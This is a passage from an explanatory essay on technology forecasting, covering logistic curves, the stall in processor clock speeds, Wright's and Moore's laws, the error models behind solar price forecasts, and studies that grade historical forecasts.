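Some slowdowns come from within the process. A technology may grow exponentially at first and then level off as it approaches a physical limit or runs out of buyers. The usual model for this is the logistic curve, also called an S-curve:

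L(t) = K / (1 + e^(−rt))

Here K is the ceiling, r is the early growth rate, and t counts the years from the halfway point, so it is negative early on. Far below the ceiling, the curve is almost identical to the exponential K·e^(rt). Dividing the logistic by this exponential gives 1 / (1 + e^(rt)), which equals 1 − L/K. In other words, the percentage by which the logistic lies below the exponential is the same as the percentage of the ceiling it has reached:

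| Share of ceiling reached | Logistic lies below exponential by | Exponential divided by logistic |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 1.01 |
| 5% | 5% | 1.05 |
| 10% | 10% | 1.11 |
| 50% | 50% | 2 |
| 90% | 90% | 10 |

When a technology is at 5% of its ceiling, a forecaster would have to spot a 5% gap between exponential growth and growth that levels off, and for most technologies ordinary noise is larger than that. Suppose the technology doubles every year at first. At the 5% mark, it is still growing at a rate that would multiply it by 1.93 in a year instead of 2. With random shocks of 10% a year, a forecaster would need about three decades of data at that growth rate to be reasonably confident of the difference. But the technology will reach half its ceiling in a little over four years, when the exponential forecast will be twice the true figure, and about three years later the forecast will be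 ten times the true figure.

The position of the ceiling is just as hard to find. If the technology stands at 5 units today, a ceiling of 100 puts it 5% below the exponential and a ceiling of 1,000 puts it 0.5% below. The ceilings differ by a factor of ten, but the curves so far differ by less than 5%. A good fit to early data is therefore no evidence for or against a ceiling, and a forecaster who fits an S-curve to such data will get a value of K that depends mostly on noise.

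### The processor that was going to reach 10 GHz

Computer processors work in steps, and the clock speed is the number of steps per second. One gigahertz (GHz) is a billion steps per second. For a long time, raising the clock speed was one of the main ways to make a computer faster. Patrick Gelsinger of Intel, the leading maker of processors for personal computers, reviewed the record at a conference in February 2001. His paper, *Microprocessors for the New Millennium* (Gelsinger, 2001), reported that clock speeds had risen fiftyfold in the previous decade and were now almost doubling every two years.

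Forecasters had already been too cautious about processors. In 1989 Intel extrapolated 20 years of data and projected that a processor in 2000 would run at over 0.25 GHz. Its Pentium 4, released that year, ran at 1.5 GHz. Clock speeds had also flattened out in the mid-1980s, then started rising again when manufacturers switched to CMOS, a different type of transistor circuit. Anyone who had fitted an S-curve to that plateau would have wrongly concluded that speeds had reached their limit.

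So in 2001 there was some reason to make bold forecasts. Gelsinger projected 20 to 30 GHz for 2010, which was below the trend, since doubling every two years from 1.5 GHz would give 48 GHz. AnandTech's *10GHz by 2005 running at < 1 volt*, an article on a hardware news site, predicted 8 to 10 GHz within five years. In spring 2002, Intel spoke of taking the Pentium 4's design to "the 10 GHz space".

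The trend held for a while. Intel reached 3.06 GHz in November 2002, double its speed of two years earlier. Two and a half years later, according to AnandTech, its fastest Pentium 4 ran at only 3.8 GHz, when the trend pointed to about 7.3 GHz. Growth had dropped from 41% a year to about 9%. Intel had shelved a faster design, codenamed Tejas, in May 2004, as TweakTown recounts. It then abandoned a planned 4 GHz Pentium, and no 20 GHz processor went on sale in 2010.

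The standard tools would not have helped much. A random walk with drift that starts from 3.06 GHz in 2002, with assumed shocks of 15% a year, gives a 95% range of about 4.6 to 11.6 GHz two and a half years later. The true figure, 3.8 GHz, is well below that range because the model allows for accumulating shocks but not for a change in the drift. Restarting the forecast from 3.8 GHz in 2005 with the old growth rate would still have given over 21 GHz by 2010. The forecaster would also have had to replace the old rate with the recent 9% a year, which gives about 6 GHz.

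The cause was heat. The power that a processor uses to switch its transistors is roughly proportional to the clock speed times the square of the voltage. As engineers made transistors smaller, they could also lower the voltage, which allowed faster clocks. Cutting the voltage by 30%, for example, halves the power, so the clock can run twice as fast for the same heat. But smaller transistors also have thinner insulation, and current leaks through it even when they are supposed to be off. This leakage had been a minor nuisance, but it grew exponentially as transistors shrank. AnandTech put the heat from the 3.8 GHz chip at up to 115 watts, with 35% to 50% of it caused by leakage. Signals in the chip's longer wires were also barely getting faster, and memory was falling further behind the processor, which made matters worse.

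Enthusiasts with special cooling had exceeded this limit, pushing a Pentium 4 past 5 GHz, as Tom's Hardware's *The Mother of All CPU Charts 2005/2006* notes. An analyst quoted by CDRinfo thought Intel could probably have made a 4 GHz chip, but that testing it would have cost far more than the few thousand likely sales could justify. The limit depended on what buyers would pay and how much heat a cheap fan could remove, so it is even harder to find from a chart of past speeds.

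The trend in clock speed also broke more sharply than the trend in performance, which was what users cared about. Between the 3.06 and 3.8 GHz chips, clock speed rose by about a quarter, but the score on a standard test of whole-number calculations rose by 43%. Intel began putting several processors on one chip, which can raise performance without a faster clock if programmers write software that splits up the work.

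### Could anyone have seen it coming?

Understanding the mechanism made it possible to foresee trouble well before it showed up in the data. In the same 2001 talk, Gelsinger extended the trends in transistor numbers, chip size, voltage and clock speed to 2008 and worked out how much power such chips would need. He called the result "excessive and prohibitively large for any practical application", concluded that "business as usual" could not continue, and recommended putting several processors on one chip. Clock speeds were then still almost doubling every two years, and they kept up that pace for nearly two more years.

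Any forecaster can copy his method, which is to extend the trend of interest along with the other quantities that have to move with it, such as power, cost or raw materials, and see whether any of them becomes absurd. If one does, the trend can't continue unless somebody changes how it relates to that quantity.

Yet Gelsinger ended the talk by predicting clock speeds of 20 to 30 GHz. This was compatible with his argument, which implied that something had to change but not whether it would be the clock speed, the number of transistors or the voltage. The industry had also already escaped one plateau by changing its circuits. Even in 2005, when the slowdown was obvious, AnandTech argued that leakage would not stop progress, partly because Intel expected new insulating materials to cut one kind of leakage more than a hundredfold.

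In 2001, the physics supported a conditional forecast that clock speeds would keep doubling if engineers found a cheap way to keep the heat down, and would stall within a few years if they didn't. Turning this into an ordinary forecast requires a probability that engineers would find one, which can't be read off a chart of past clock speeds. The resulting forecast also has two separate likely outcomes, so its average can be far from both. If a forecaster had thought it equally likely that the trend would continue to 48 GHz in 2010 or stall at 5 GHz, the average would have been 26.5 GHz, which is inside Gelsinger's range but far from either outcome.

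## How well can the cost of an existing technology be forecast?

Clock speed is only one series, and it is famous because its trend broke. To see how well trends hold in general, researchers have collected price records for dozens of products and run hindcasts on each. They usually measure progress by the inflation-adjusted cost of one unit, because that figure exists for products as different as beer and transistors. This measure is crude and misses much of the improvement in products like televisions, since a television counts as one unit whether its picture is good or bad.

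### Two laws of falling cost

Moore's law originally concerned the number of transistors on a chip, which Gordon Moore of Intel predicted would double every two years. In its general form, the cost of a technology falls exponentially with time:

cost(t) = cost(0) · e^(−at)

With a = 0.10, for example, cost falls by about 9.5% every year.

Wright's law comes from Theodore Wright's 1936 study of aeroplane manufacture. It relates cost to cumulative output, the total that manufacturers have ever made:

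cost = B · (cumulative output)^(−b)

Each doubling of cumulative output multiplies the cost by 2^(−b), so the cost falls by the same percentage each time, called the learning rate. ITRPV (2026), a roadmap that solar manufacturers and research institutes publish each year, puts the learning rate for solar modules at 26% over 1976–2025. Cumulative shipments rose from 3.1 gigawatts (GW, a billion watts) at the end of 2003 to 3,178 GW at the end of 2025, which is ten doublings. At a 26% learning rate, ten doublings would cut the price to about 5% of its starting level.

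Under Moore's law, a technology gets cheaper with time whatever people do, but under Wright's law, it gets cheaper only if people keep making it, so waiting without producing it would not lower its cost. The usual explanation for Wright's law is that manufacturers learn by doing.

Wright's law and Moore's law are hard to tell apart in past data because output usually grows exponentially. If cumulative output grows as e^(rt), Wright's law makes cost fall as e^(−brt), which is Moore's law, e^(−at), with a = br. Solar's cumulative output doubled ten times in 22 years, or once every 2.2 years. At that pace, a 26% fall in cost per doubling equals a 13% fall per year.

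### Which law forecasts better?

*Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2013) used hindcasts to test six formulas on 62 technologies, each with 10 to 39 years of data. The first three were Moore's law, Wright's law and Wright's law with a one-year lag. The fourth used annual output, to capture savings from large factories rather than from accumulated experience. The fifth combined annual and cumulative output. The sixth combined cumulative output with time, and it fitted past data well but forecast so badly that the paper left it out of the final comparison.

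Wright's law gave the most accurate forecasts, with Moore's law close behind. The gap appeared mostly at long horizons and was only borderline statistically significant. Errors varied about ten times as much between technologies as between formulas, so accuracy depends more on the technology being forecast than on the formula used.

The comparison also favors Wright's law, which predicts cost from cumulative output. In a hindcast, researchers can look up how much manufacturers went on to produce, but a real forecaster has to predict it. Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017) state in *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* that they assume future output is known. Even with this advantage, Wright's law performed about as well as Moore's law on their 51 products.

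Output can be very hard to predict. *Universality and predictability of technology diffusion* (Wagenvoort, Lafond and colleagues, 2026) gives a 90% probability that solar panels will supply between 18 and 290 trillion kilowatt-hours a year by 2050. The top of that range is 16 times the bottom, or four doublings. If cumulative module output were equally uncertain, the prices predicted by Wright's law with a 26% learning rate would differ by more than a factor of three, even if the learning rate were exactly right. Forecasters also have to decide whose output counts. *The structure of technological learning*, a study of machines that make hydrogen from water, concludes that forecasts with the same learning rate can differ materially depending on how far experience spreads between regions and designs.

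Wright's law and Moore's law give different forecasts when output stops growing exponentially, as may be happening with solar. According to ITRPV, manufacturers shipped 703 GW of modules in 2024 and 706 GW in 2025. If shipments stay at 706 GW a year, the next doubling of cumulative output will take four and a half years and the one after that nine. Under Wright's law, the price would fall by about 6.5% a year at first and about 3% a year later. Starting from 9 cents a watt, it would reach 5.4 cents after ten years, compared with 3.3 cents under Moore's law with a = 0.10.

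Which of these to believe depends on whether more output causes costs to fall. Lafond and colleagues list several reasons for doubt. Lower prices increase sales, so falling costs may cause at least some of the growth in output. Firms may also invest in research because they expect large sales, in which case the research lowers costs and output only rises alongside it. They also cite a study of fields where costs had fallen exponentially even though experience, measured by patents, had not grown exponentially. This matters a lot to a government that subsidises solar panels to make them cheaper, because it is relying on a conditional forecast that more output will lower costs. Past data can't show whether that forecast is right if output and costs both followed smooth trends.

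### How quickly the errors grow

Farmer and Lafond wanted to know how large the errors of such forecasts are, and whether a forecaster can predict their size in advance. They used the random walk with drift, in which shocks accumulate, and estimated the drift as the average of the last m yearly changes in the logarithm of the cost. If K is the volatility, meaning the standard deviation of those yearly changes, the variance of the forecast error h years ahead is

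K² · (h + h²/m)

The h term comes from the accumulating shocks, and the h²/m term comes from error in the estimated drift. An average of m noisy changes has a variance of K²/m, and the error in that average recurs in each of the h years, which multiplies its variance by h². The two terms are equal when the horizon equals the number of past changes, and at longer horizons the error in the drift contributes more.

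The table shows how much a longer record helps. It uses a volatility of 0.15, the figure for solar modules, and treats it as known. A "typical error" is one standard deviation, written as the factor by which the forecast is too high or too low.

| Years ahead | h + h²/m, for m = 5 | Typical error | h + h²/m, for m = 33 | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.2 | 1.18 | 1.03 | 1.16 |
| 5 | 10 | 1.61 | 5.8 | 1.43 |
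| 10 | 30 | 2.27 | 13.0 | 1.72 |
| 20 | 100 | 4.48 | 32.1 | 2.34 |

A forecast of next year's price based on 5 past price changes is almost as accurate as one based on 33. For a price 20 years away, the typical error with 5 changes is nearly twice as large as with 33. In practice the short record is even worse, because 5 changes also give a poor estimate of the volatility.

To test the formula, Farmer and Lafond ran 6,391 hindcasts up to 20 years ahead, each time fitting the model to only the five latest cost changes. The errors grew with the horizon at about the rate the formula predicted, but the squared errors were roughly twice as large as predicted.

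Their explanation is that shocks are autocorrelated, meaning that a good year for cost reduction tends to come after another good year. They added this to the model by carrying part of each shock into the following year:

change in log cost = μ + v(t) + θ · v(t − 1)

Here μ is the drift, v(t) is this year's new shock, and θ is the share of last year's shock that carries over into this year. With θ = 0.63, an unexpected fall of 10% this year brings a further fall of about 6% next year. Shocks therefore cancel out less than in an ordinary random walk, and over long horizons the variance is nearly twice as large. Averaging prices over each year can create autocorrelation, so some of it may be an artifact of the data.

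The value of 0.63 needs some scepticism because Farmer and Lafond chose it to match the errors, so the match can't count as a successful prediction. Their estimates of θ from the individual technologies averaged about 0.25, which was too low to account for the errors. Still, this single value fitted the errors at nearly all 20 horizons as well as the overall shape of their distribution, which it could easily have failed to do.

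They also found that using more past data improved the forecasts. When they lengthened the window from 4 changes to 16, the errors shrank about as much as they would if the process were stationary. If drift and volatility keep changing, old data should be misleading, and forecasts should get worse once the window is long enough.

But their sample of technologies was odd. They used whatever data they could find, and they class 39 of the 53 technologies as chemicals. Long records also produce far more hindcasts than short ones. The price of milk in the United States, with 79 years of data, accounts for about a fifth of the 6,391 hindcasts. They found that giving each technology equal weight, or removing half of them at random, made no qualitative difference to the results.

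A more serious limit is that the technologies were selected using the full record. The study started with 66 and removed 13 whose costs showed no statistically significant fall, including crude oil, cane sugar and nuclear electricity, because its subject was technologies that improve. A forecaster in 1975 could not have made that selection, because they would not have known which costs would turn out to have fallen significantly by 1990.

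The hindcasts support the claim that if a technology's cost is in lasting decline, forecasts of it will miss by about as much as the corrected formula implies. They don't show how likely a decline is to last. The fraction of technologies that failed the test, 13 of 66, is little help in estimating that, because the 66 weren't chosen at random.

### What the model forecast for solar panels

Farmer and Lafond used the model to forecast the price of solar modules up to 2030. They started from a 2013 price of $0.82 a watt and 33 past changes, which gave a drift of −0.10 and a volatility of 0.15. With the correction for autocorrelation, the variance of the error becomes

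K² · A / (1 + θ²), where A = −2θ + (1 + 2θ(m − 1)/m + θ²)(h + h²/m)

For 2025, h is 12, and the forecast works out as follows:

- The median price is 0.82 × e^(−0.10 × 12), or about $0.25 in 2013 dollars.
- h + h²/m is 12 + 144/33, or 16.4. With θ = 0.63, A comes to 41.6, and dividing by 1 + θ² gives 29.8.
- The standard deviation of the log price is 0.15 × √29.8, or 0.82. (That this matches the starting price is a coincidence.)

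The 95% range therefore runs from about 5 cents to $1.23, wide enough to include a price 50% higher than in 2013. The forecast is still informative for some purposes, since it implies a 93% chance that modules would be cheaper in 2025 than in 2013.

ITRPV reports an average spot price of 9 cents a watt at the end of 2025. US consumer prices rose by about 38% between 2013 and 2025, so this is about 6.5 cents in 2013 dollars. That is 1.6 standard deviations below the model's median forecast. Under the model, a price that low or lower had about a 5% chance.

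The forecast passed, but not comfortably. Its median was nearly four times too high. Assuming the price would stay at its 2013 level would have given a figure nearly 13 times too high, so following the trend was much better than assuming no change. A single outcome in the bottom 5% of the forecast distribution also proves little, because one in twenty should fall there.

The 9-cent price may not be the right one to use, because module makers had built far too many factories. According to ITRPV, they could produce about 1,460 GW a year at the end of 2025, roughly twice what they shipped. pv magazine USA's *ITRPV says solar module prices fell 50% in 2023* (2024) reports that prices halved that year as shipments grew. That fall differs from the expected change by about four times the model's volatility. With normally distributed shocks, it should happen less than once in ten thousand years,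 although year-end spot prices probably vary more than the prices behind the forecast.

By 2025, some manufacturers were selling at a loss. PV Tech's *The PV Review, 2025* reports losses of $1.54 billion at China's four largest module makers. Prices can't stay below cost indefinitely, and the spot price rose by about a cent during 2025 after the Chinese government intervened. Prices also vary by country. In the United States, where tariffs raise the price of imported modules, buyers paid just over 28 cents a watt in the three months to November 2025, according to PV Tech.

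The table compares the forecast with three possible outcomes. The middle row assumes, purely for illustration, that manufacturers would have had to charge 50% more than the spot price to cover their costs.

| Price used as the outcome | In 2013 dollars | Standard deviations below the median, θ = 0.63 | Standard deviations below the median, θ = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spot price, 9 cents | 6.5 cents | 1.6 | 2.2 |
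| Spot price plus 50%, 13.5 cents | 9.8 cents | 1.1 | 1.5 |
| US price, 28 cents | 20 cents | 0.2 | 0.3 |

Overcapacity explains part of the forecast error but probably not all of it, since even the 13.5-cent price is well below the median forecast. The US price almost exactly matches the model's forecast, but it is a poor test of the model because it partly reflects trade policy.

The last column shows how much the correction for autocorrelation affects the forecast. Without it, the spot price falls outside the 95% range. A forecaster looking only at solar prices would have had little reason to make the correction, because Farmer and Lafond estimated a θ of only 0.05 from those prices. Using that figure would have put the outcome 2.1 standard deviations below the median, again outside the range. The wider range came from hindcasts on chemicals, milk and other unrelated products. This is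 a good reason to pool data across technologies, even when the one being forecast has a fairly long record.

### Models against experts

Most people who need a cost forecast ask experts. *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts* (Meng, Way and colleagues, 2021) tested this approach against four models based on Moore's and Wright's laws. The study used six energy technologies for which experts had already given probabilistic cost forecasts, ran the models from a similar starting point, and compared both sets of forecasts with actual costs in 2019.

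The models' medians were closer than the experts' to the 2019 cost for five of the six technologies, as CORDIS's *How reliable are forecasts of future energy technology costs* reports. The models' ranges from the 5th to the 95th percentile, which should contain the outcome 90% of the time, also did so much more often than the experts' ranges. Savage, Davis and colleagues (2021) write in *A strategy to improve expert technology forecasts* that reviews of past forecasts more generally have found that outcomes fell outside experts' ranges too often.

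This is decent evidence that experts' ranges are too narrow, but weaker evidence about which method has the better median. No forecast extended more than ten years ahead. All the methods underestimated progress in almost all the technologies, and Meng and colleagues think the likely cause was change across the energy sector, driven by policy and markets. If so, the same shock affected all six technologies, and the comparison is closer to one test than to six. A method that happened to be more optimistic would have looked better on nearly all the technologies.

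Longer projections have also been too pessimistic. *Are we too pessimistic?* (Vatankhah Ghadim, Haas and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 40 studies containing 150 long-term scenarios for renewable energy. Most of the studies put the cost of a large solar plant in 2050 at between $160 and $630 per kilowatt. The world average had already fallen to about $500 by 2023, and pv magazine reports that about half of the 2050 projections were already level with current prices.

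Nobody can score a projection for 2050 yet, and some of these figures were scenario assumptions rather than best guesses. But costs would have to rise by a quarter for the $630 projection to be right, and almost everyone expects them to fall over that period.

In pv magazine's *The future arrived early*, several of the reviewers explain the bias. Many studies started from out-of-date costs. Learning rates for solar panels and batteries have been fairly stable, but modellers often assumed too few doublings of output. They could be right about Wright's law and still get the cost wrong because they underestimated how many panels people would install. Official forecasters have been lowering their projections. The US National Renewable Energy Laboratory more than halved its cost projection for 2050 between its 2015 and 2024 editions.

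These are costs for a whole plant, which are harder to forecast than module prices. At 9 cents a watt, modules account for only $90 of the $500 per kilowatt, and the rest goes on things such as frames, wiring and labour. Farmer and Lafond, who had no consistent historical data for these other costs, note that they have not fallen as fast as module prices. Even a very good forecast of module prices would therefore leave most of the plant's cost uncertain.

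### Why nuclear power went the other way

Nuclear power and solar panels both came into use in the late 1950s. By 2013, the price of a watt of solar capacity had fallen by a factor of about 2,330, while Farmer and Lafond describe the cost of nuclear electricity in the United States as highly variable but generally two to three times higher than at the start. (Their estimated drift of +0.13 a year would imply a twelvefold rise over 20 years of data, but the estimate depends only on the first and last figures in a very noisy series.)

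For several decades, expert forecasts of US nuclear costs were too low by about a factor of three, whereas forecasts of solar costs were too high. The solar record therefore doesn't show that experts are always too pessimistic about technology, and cutting the nuclear forecasts to correct for pessimism would have made them worse.

A simple trend might have done better, since the random walk with drift does not require costs to fall. Once nuclear costs had risen for several years, the model would have forecast further rises. But Farmer and Lafond removed nuclear power before running their hindcasts, so they did not test this.

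One common explanation for the difference is that solar panels are modular. A factory makes huge numbers of identical panels, so engineers can try a small change and, if it works, apply it to every panel made afterwards. A nuclear plant takes years to build, and its builders have to adapt a complicated design to the site and to local rules. They get far fewer chances to learn, and what they learn on one plant may not apply to the next. Small units are also less risky to invest in and can spread faster, according to *Probabilities of reaching required diffusion of granular energy technologies in European countries*. Faster spread gives them more doublings of output, but it also makes their growth harder to project.

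Another part of the explanation is that the product changed. Farmer and Lafond point out that the expense of making power stations cleaner and safer has affected the price of both coal and nuclear electricity. A kilowatt-hour from a later reactor counts as the same unit as one from an early reactor, even if the later reactor is much safer. Some of the increase in cost therefore paid for improvements that the price per unit doesn't measure, just as the price of a television doesn't reflect all of the improvement in televisions.

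*Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies* describes an attempt by Sievert and colleagues (2024) to turn the idea of modularity into a forecasting method. Because experts forecast costs badly, the team instead asked them to rate how complex a technology's components are and how much customers need them adapted. The team then matched the ratings to the learning rates of similar past technologies. When they tested the method on solar panels, onshore wind and concentrated solar power, the projected ranges overlapped with actual costs by 83% to 100%. That is encouraging, but all three technologies already had well-known histories, and an expert who knows that solar panels became cheap may be more inclined to rate them as simple.

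Farmer and Lafond's data also include exceptions. Free-standing gas cookers are simple, standardized and easy to make in a factory, yet their cost fell by only about 1% a year, too little for them to stay in the sample. Geothermal electricity became about 5% cheaper a year, even though developers have to drill wells to suit the local rock. Modularity is a reason to expect faster progress, but if a technology has a long price record, that record is better evidence.

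## Can a technology that does not yet exist be forecast?

A technology that nobody has built has no price history to extrapolate. People still forecast such technologies, often decades ahead, although some philosophers have argued that forecasting them is impossible in principle.

### Popper's argument

The philosopher of science Karl Popper gave the best-known version of the argument in the preface to *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957). He was attacking the idea that history follows laws that would let someone predict its course. His argument runs roughly like this:

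1. The growth of knowledge strongly influences the course of history.
2. Nobody can predict by scientific methods how scientific knowledge will grow.
3. So nobody can predict the course of history.

The argument depends mainly on its second step. Popper's reason for that step is that people can't know today what they will only discover tomorrow. If a physicist could work out now the theory her field will reach in 2050, the field would already have that theory. He thought that a computer, or a whole society of scientists, also couldn't predict its own future results before producing them.

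Alasdair MacIntyre illustrated this in *After Virtue* (1981) with a story about the wheel, which is also Kay's example of something nobody could have imagined beforehand. In the Stone Age, one person tells another that someone will invent the wheel within ten years. The other asks what a wheel is. The forecaster describes a rim, spokes, a hub and an axle, then realises that he has just invented the wheel himself, so nobody else is going to. MacIntyre concludes that nobody can predict an invention that consists of a radically new concept, since stating the prediction requires the concept.

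This is a good argument against stating the content of a discovery before anyone makes it, but a forecast doesn't need that content. The Stone Age forecaster could have said that within ten years someone would find a way for one person to move a load that then took four. His friend could check that ten years later, even though the forecast doesn't say how the invention works. Similarly, mathematicians knew exactly what Fermat's last theorem stated for over 350 years before it was proved, so in 1990 someone could have given a 20% chance of a proof by 2000 without knowing how the proof would work.

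Sometimes a forecaster can predict part of a discovery's content. In 1871 the chemist Dmitri Mendeleev used a gap in his periodic table to estimate the atomic weight and density of an unknown element. Gallium, discovered four years later, matched his description well. Popper could accept this, because Mendeleev already had the theory he based the prediction on.

The argument leaves forecasters with two serious problems. They can't list inventions that nobody has conceived, which is the problem of unlisted outcomes again. And if they know only what an invention will do, they can't measure how much work is left. On the morning of 19 September 1994, Andrew Wiles was close to giving up on a gap in his proof of Fermat's last theorem, and he fixed it that day. Nobody understood the proof better, yet he couldn't tell that he was so close. But one surprise doesn't show that such estimates are worthless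 on average. Someone who gives a 1% chance of success on each of a hundred mornings should expect about one success.

### Nuclear energy: possible, but when?

In September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, who had discovered the atomic nucleus, told a scientific meeting that anyone who looked for a source of power in the transformation of atoms was "talking moonshine". He was right about the processes he knew. Physicists could release energy by firing particles at atoms, but most particles missed, so the experiments used far more energy than they released.

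Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist living in London, read a newspaper report of the speech and soon thought of a way round the problem. If an element gave off two neutrons whenever it absorbed one, each reaction in a large enough lump could set off two more, and the process would keep itself going. Szilard applied for a patent on this chain reaction in 1934. He didn't know which element would work, or whether any would, and he wrongly suspected beryllium.

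So Szilard had a conditional forecast, that people could release nuclear energy on a large scale if such an element existed. To put a date on it, he would have needed to know when someone would find the element. In December 1938, Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann in Berlin found the evidence that uranium splits. Enrico Fermi's group in Rome had bombarded uranium with neutrons in 1934 but misread the results, so the discovery might well have come four years earlier.

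In 1939 Szilard helped to warn the US government about nuclear weapons. *When is this worrisome sort of AI going to be developed?*, an online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, points out that he could not have added that the first bomb would be ready for testing in six years. The date soon became easier to forecast. In July 1941 the MAUD committee, set up by the British government, estimated that the material for a first bomb could be ready by the end of 1943. The first test took place about a year and a half after that, in July 1945. By 1941 physicists had made the discovery that Szilard was missing in 1933, and most of the remaining uncertainty was about engineering and how much money governments would spend.

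Experts can also be far too pessimistic. *If Anyone Builds It* quotes an October 1903 *New York Times* article that suggested a working flying machine might take one million to ten million years. The Wright brothers flew about two months later.

### How past forecasts turned out

Stories like these can support either side. Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, complains that believers in long-range forecasting list a few predictions that look prescient, while doubters list a few that failed badly. A fairer test is to take a set of old forecasts and grade every one.

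The most famous set of forecasts comes from *The Year 2000*, a 1967 book by Herman Kahn, a nuclear strategist turned futurist, and Anthony Wiener. It lists 100 technical innovations that they considered "very likely" in the last third of the century. For *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, Albright (2002) had a panel grade them. Eight experts independently rated each forecast on a five-point scale from "Bingo" to "What?", as in "What were they thinking?", according to *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from "The Year 2000"* (Muehlhauser, 2016). A forecast passed if its average rating was at least "Okay", meaning a good prediction of something that had materialised.

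About 45% of the forecasts passed. The best-rated included the pervasive use of computers in business and direct satellite broadcasts to homes. The worst-rated included human hibernation for months or years and mining with nuclear explosives.

Whether 45% is a good result depends partly on how confident Kahn and Wiener were. They wrote that they would probably agree with 90–95% of the estimates on the list. Muehlhauser takes this to mean that they expected 90 to 95 of the innovations to arrive by 2000, and he has a good argument. They also gave a shorter list of "less likely" innovations, which they called even-money bets "give or take a factor of five". The upper end of that range is odds of five to one, or 83%, so they must have thought the innovations on the main list were more likely than that. Someone who gave each of 100 forecasts a 90% chance and got 45 right would have a Brier score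 of 0.45, much worse than the 0.25 for answering 50% every time.

Older predictions did no better. Wise (1976), in *The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940*, found that fewer than half of a set of American predictions had come true or were coming true, and that technical expertise made little difference to accuracy.

Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues (2013), in *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts*, used a stricter test of timing. They counted a forecast as successful only if the event happened within 30% of the forecast horizon on either side of the predicted year. For a ten-year forecast made in 1990, that means between 1997 and 2003. By this test, the success rate was 38–39% for forecasts up to ten years ahead and 14% for longer ones, even though the longer forecasts were allowed larger errors.

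Of the nine forecast attributes the study compared, only time horizon and method had a statistically significant effect on accuracy. Quantitative methods such as trend extrapolation were the most accurate overall, but experts' forecasts had the highest share of events that eventually happened, whether or not on the predicted date. Fye and colleagues conclude that experts are best at predicting whether something will happen, and that quantitative methods are best for predicting when. This fits Szilard's case. However, the researchers didn't assign methods to forecasters at random, and experts may have chosen events that were more likely to happen. Forecasts were as likely to be too early as too late, so adding a few years to every date would not have corrected them.

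Alexander Kott and Philip Perconti, two officials at the US Army Research Laboratory, report a much more favorable result in *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20-30 Year Horizon*. They took 81 statements about military technology in 2020 from five sources of the 1990s, one of them a novel. Ten senior Army scientists graded them on a scale from 0 ("not true at all") to 1 ("entirely true"), and the average was 0.76.

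### Why 14% and 76% can both be right

Most of the gap between these results probably comes from how the forecasts were graded. Suppose a writer in 1996 predicted that armies would use robot scouts in 2020, and an army first used one in 2005. Under Kott and Perconti's rule, this is a full success because the technology existed by 2020. Under the 30% rule, it is a failure because 2005 is more than about seven years (30% of the 24-year horizon) from 2020.

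Kott and Perconti set a low bar for existence. A technology counted if any developed country had tested a finished system, or if anyone was offering it for sale or using it, even experimentally. They chose this bar because whether an army adopts a weapon depends on politics as well as technology. But a planner can't use this score to find out what soldiers will face in 2020. The success rate also depends on the scoring rule. Of the statements, 73% scored above one half, 81% scored one half or more, and 89% pointed to what the researchers considered a promising direction for research.

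Vague wording gives graders even more freedom. Muehlhauser quotes a 1964 forecast that "reliable weather forecasts will be in use between 1972 and 1988", with no definition of how accurate "reliable" is. Another forecast from the same year was for a central data store with "wide access", which came true in different decades depending on whether "wide" means thousands, millions or billions of people. By contrast, a 1977 forecast that American cars would average 27 to 29 miles per gallon in 2000 can be graded with little dispute.

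A strict scoring rule doesn't solve the problem if it doesn't fit the forecast. The grantmaker Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), which published Muehlhauser's review, commissioned a follow-up study of long-range forecasts that treated every forecast as a claim about when something would first happen. One 1975 forecast described the antennas that deep-space stations would have in 1985. The study scored it as wrong by 13 years because the stations already had those antennas in 1972. A 1978 forecast was that 55.2% of working-age Canadian women would have jobs in 1990. The true figure was fairly close, at 58.5%, but the forecast failed because employment had already reached 55% in 1985, just outside the permitted window. Muehlhauser advises against drawing major conclusions from the study, even though he had chosen its source documents for their seriousness.

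A third distortion is that only some forecasts survive to be graded. If 1,000 people each answer ten yes/no questions by tossing a coin, about one will get all ten right, and people may remember only that person's answers. In 2014 the press celebrated Isaac Asimov's predictions from 1964 as highly accurate, but Kott and Perconti know of no study that measured their accuracy.

Systematic studies also leave out some forecasts. The project behind Fye and colleagues' paper collected 2,279 forecasts from 300 documents and found 2,092 specific enough to assess, according to New Space Economy's *BryceTech Forecasting Retrospective Analysis and What It Says About Predicting Technology* (2026). Its analysts verified only 1,055. Events that happened probably leave more evidence than events that didn't, so the verified forecasts may be more accurate than the rest. Kott and Perconti dropped overly vague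 statements. They also deleted qualifiers, so "X may be available if research succeeds" became "X will be available". That could make a careful forecaster look wrong or more certain than they were.

None of the scores penalises forecasters for technologies they failed to mention. Kott and Perconti say this may be a far more profound limitation than the problems with grading, since an army can lose a war to a weapon it didn't foresee. A list of 81 predictions that all came true could still have left out the most important weapon of the period.

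Finally, hit rates need a baseline. Muehlhauser points out that anyone can score well by predicting that the world's population will stay above five billion. A study of mental health care is unusual in having a natural baseline. In 1981 its forecasters took 18 possible developments and predicted that nine would happen by 2011 and nine would not. They got 13 right, and someone tossing a coin would do at least that well about 5% of the time. That suggests some skill over 30 years, but the sample is small and comes from one field. New Space Economy reports that most methods in the Fye project beat random guessing, but Muehlhauser is not convinced by the project's model of a random guess.

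Despite these differences in grading, forecasts about computing and information technology were more accurate than others in all three studies. In Albright's study, forecasts about computers and communication were about 80% correct, and no other field did better than about 50%. Kott and Perconti's average scores were 0.87 for technologies that gather or process information and 0.65 for those with physical effects, such as guns and vehicles. Fye and colleagues also found that forecasts about computers and robots did best, though they could not explain why from their data.

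Albright thinks the reason is that computing already had sustained trends of rising capability and falling cost by 1967. Nobody had a computer at home then, but a forecaster could extend the trend in the cost of a calculation and ask what people would do once it was cheap. A forecast of an unbuilt product can therefore be partly justified by price trends in its parts. Human hibernation had no such trend. The method fails if a trend in the parts breaks, as the trend in clock speed did, or if the product needs more than cheap parts.

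### How quickly does accuracy fall?

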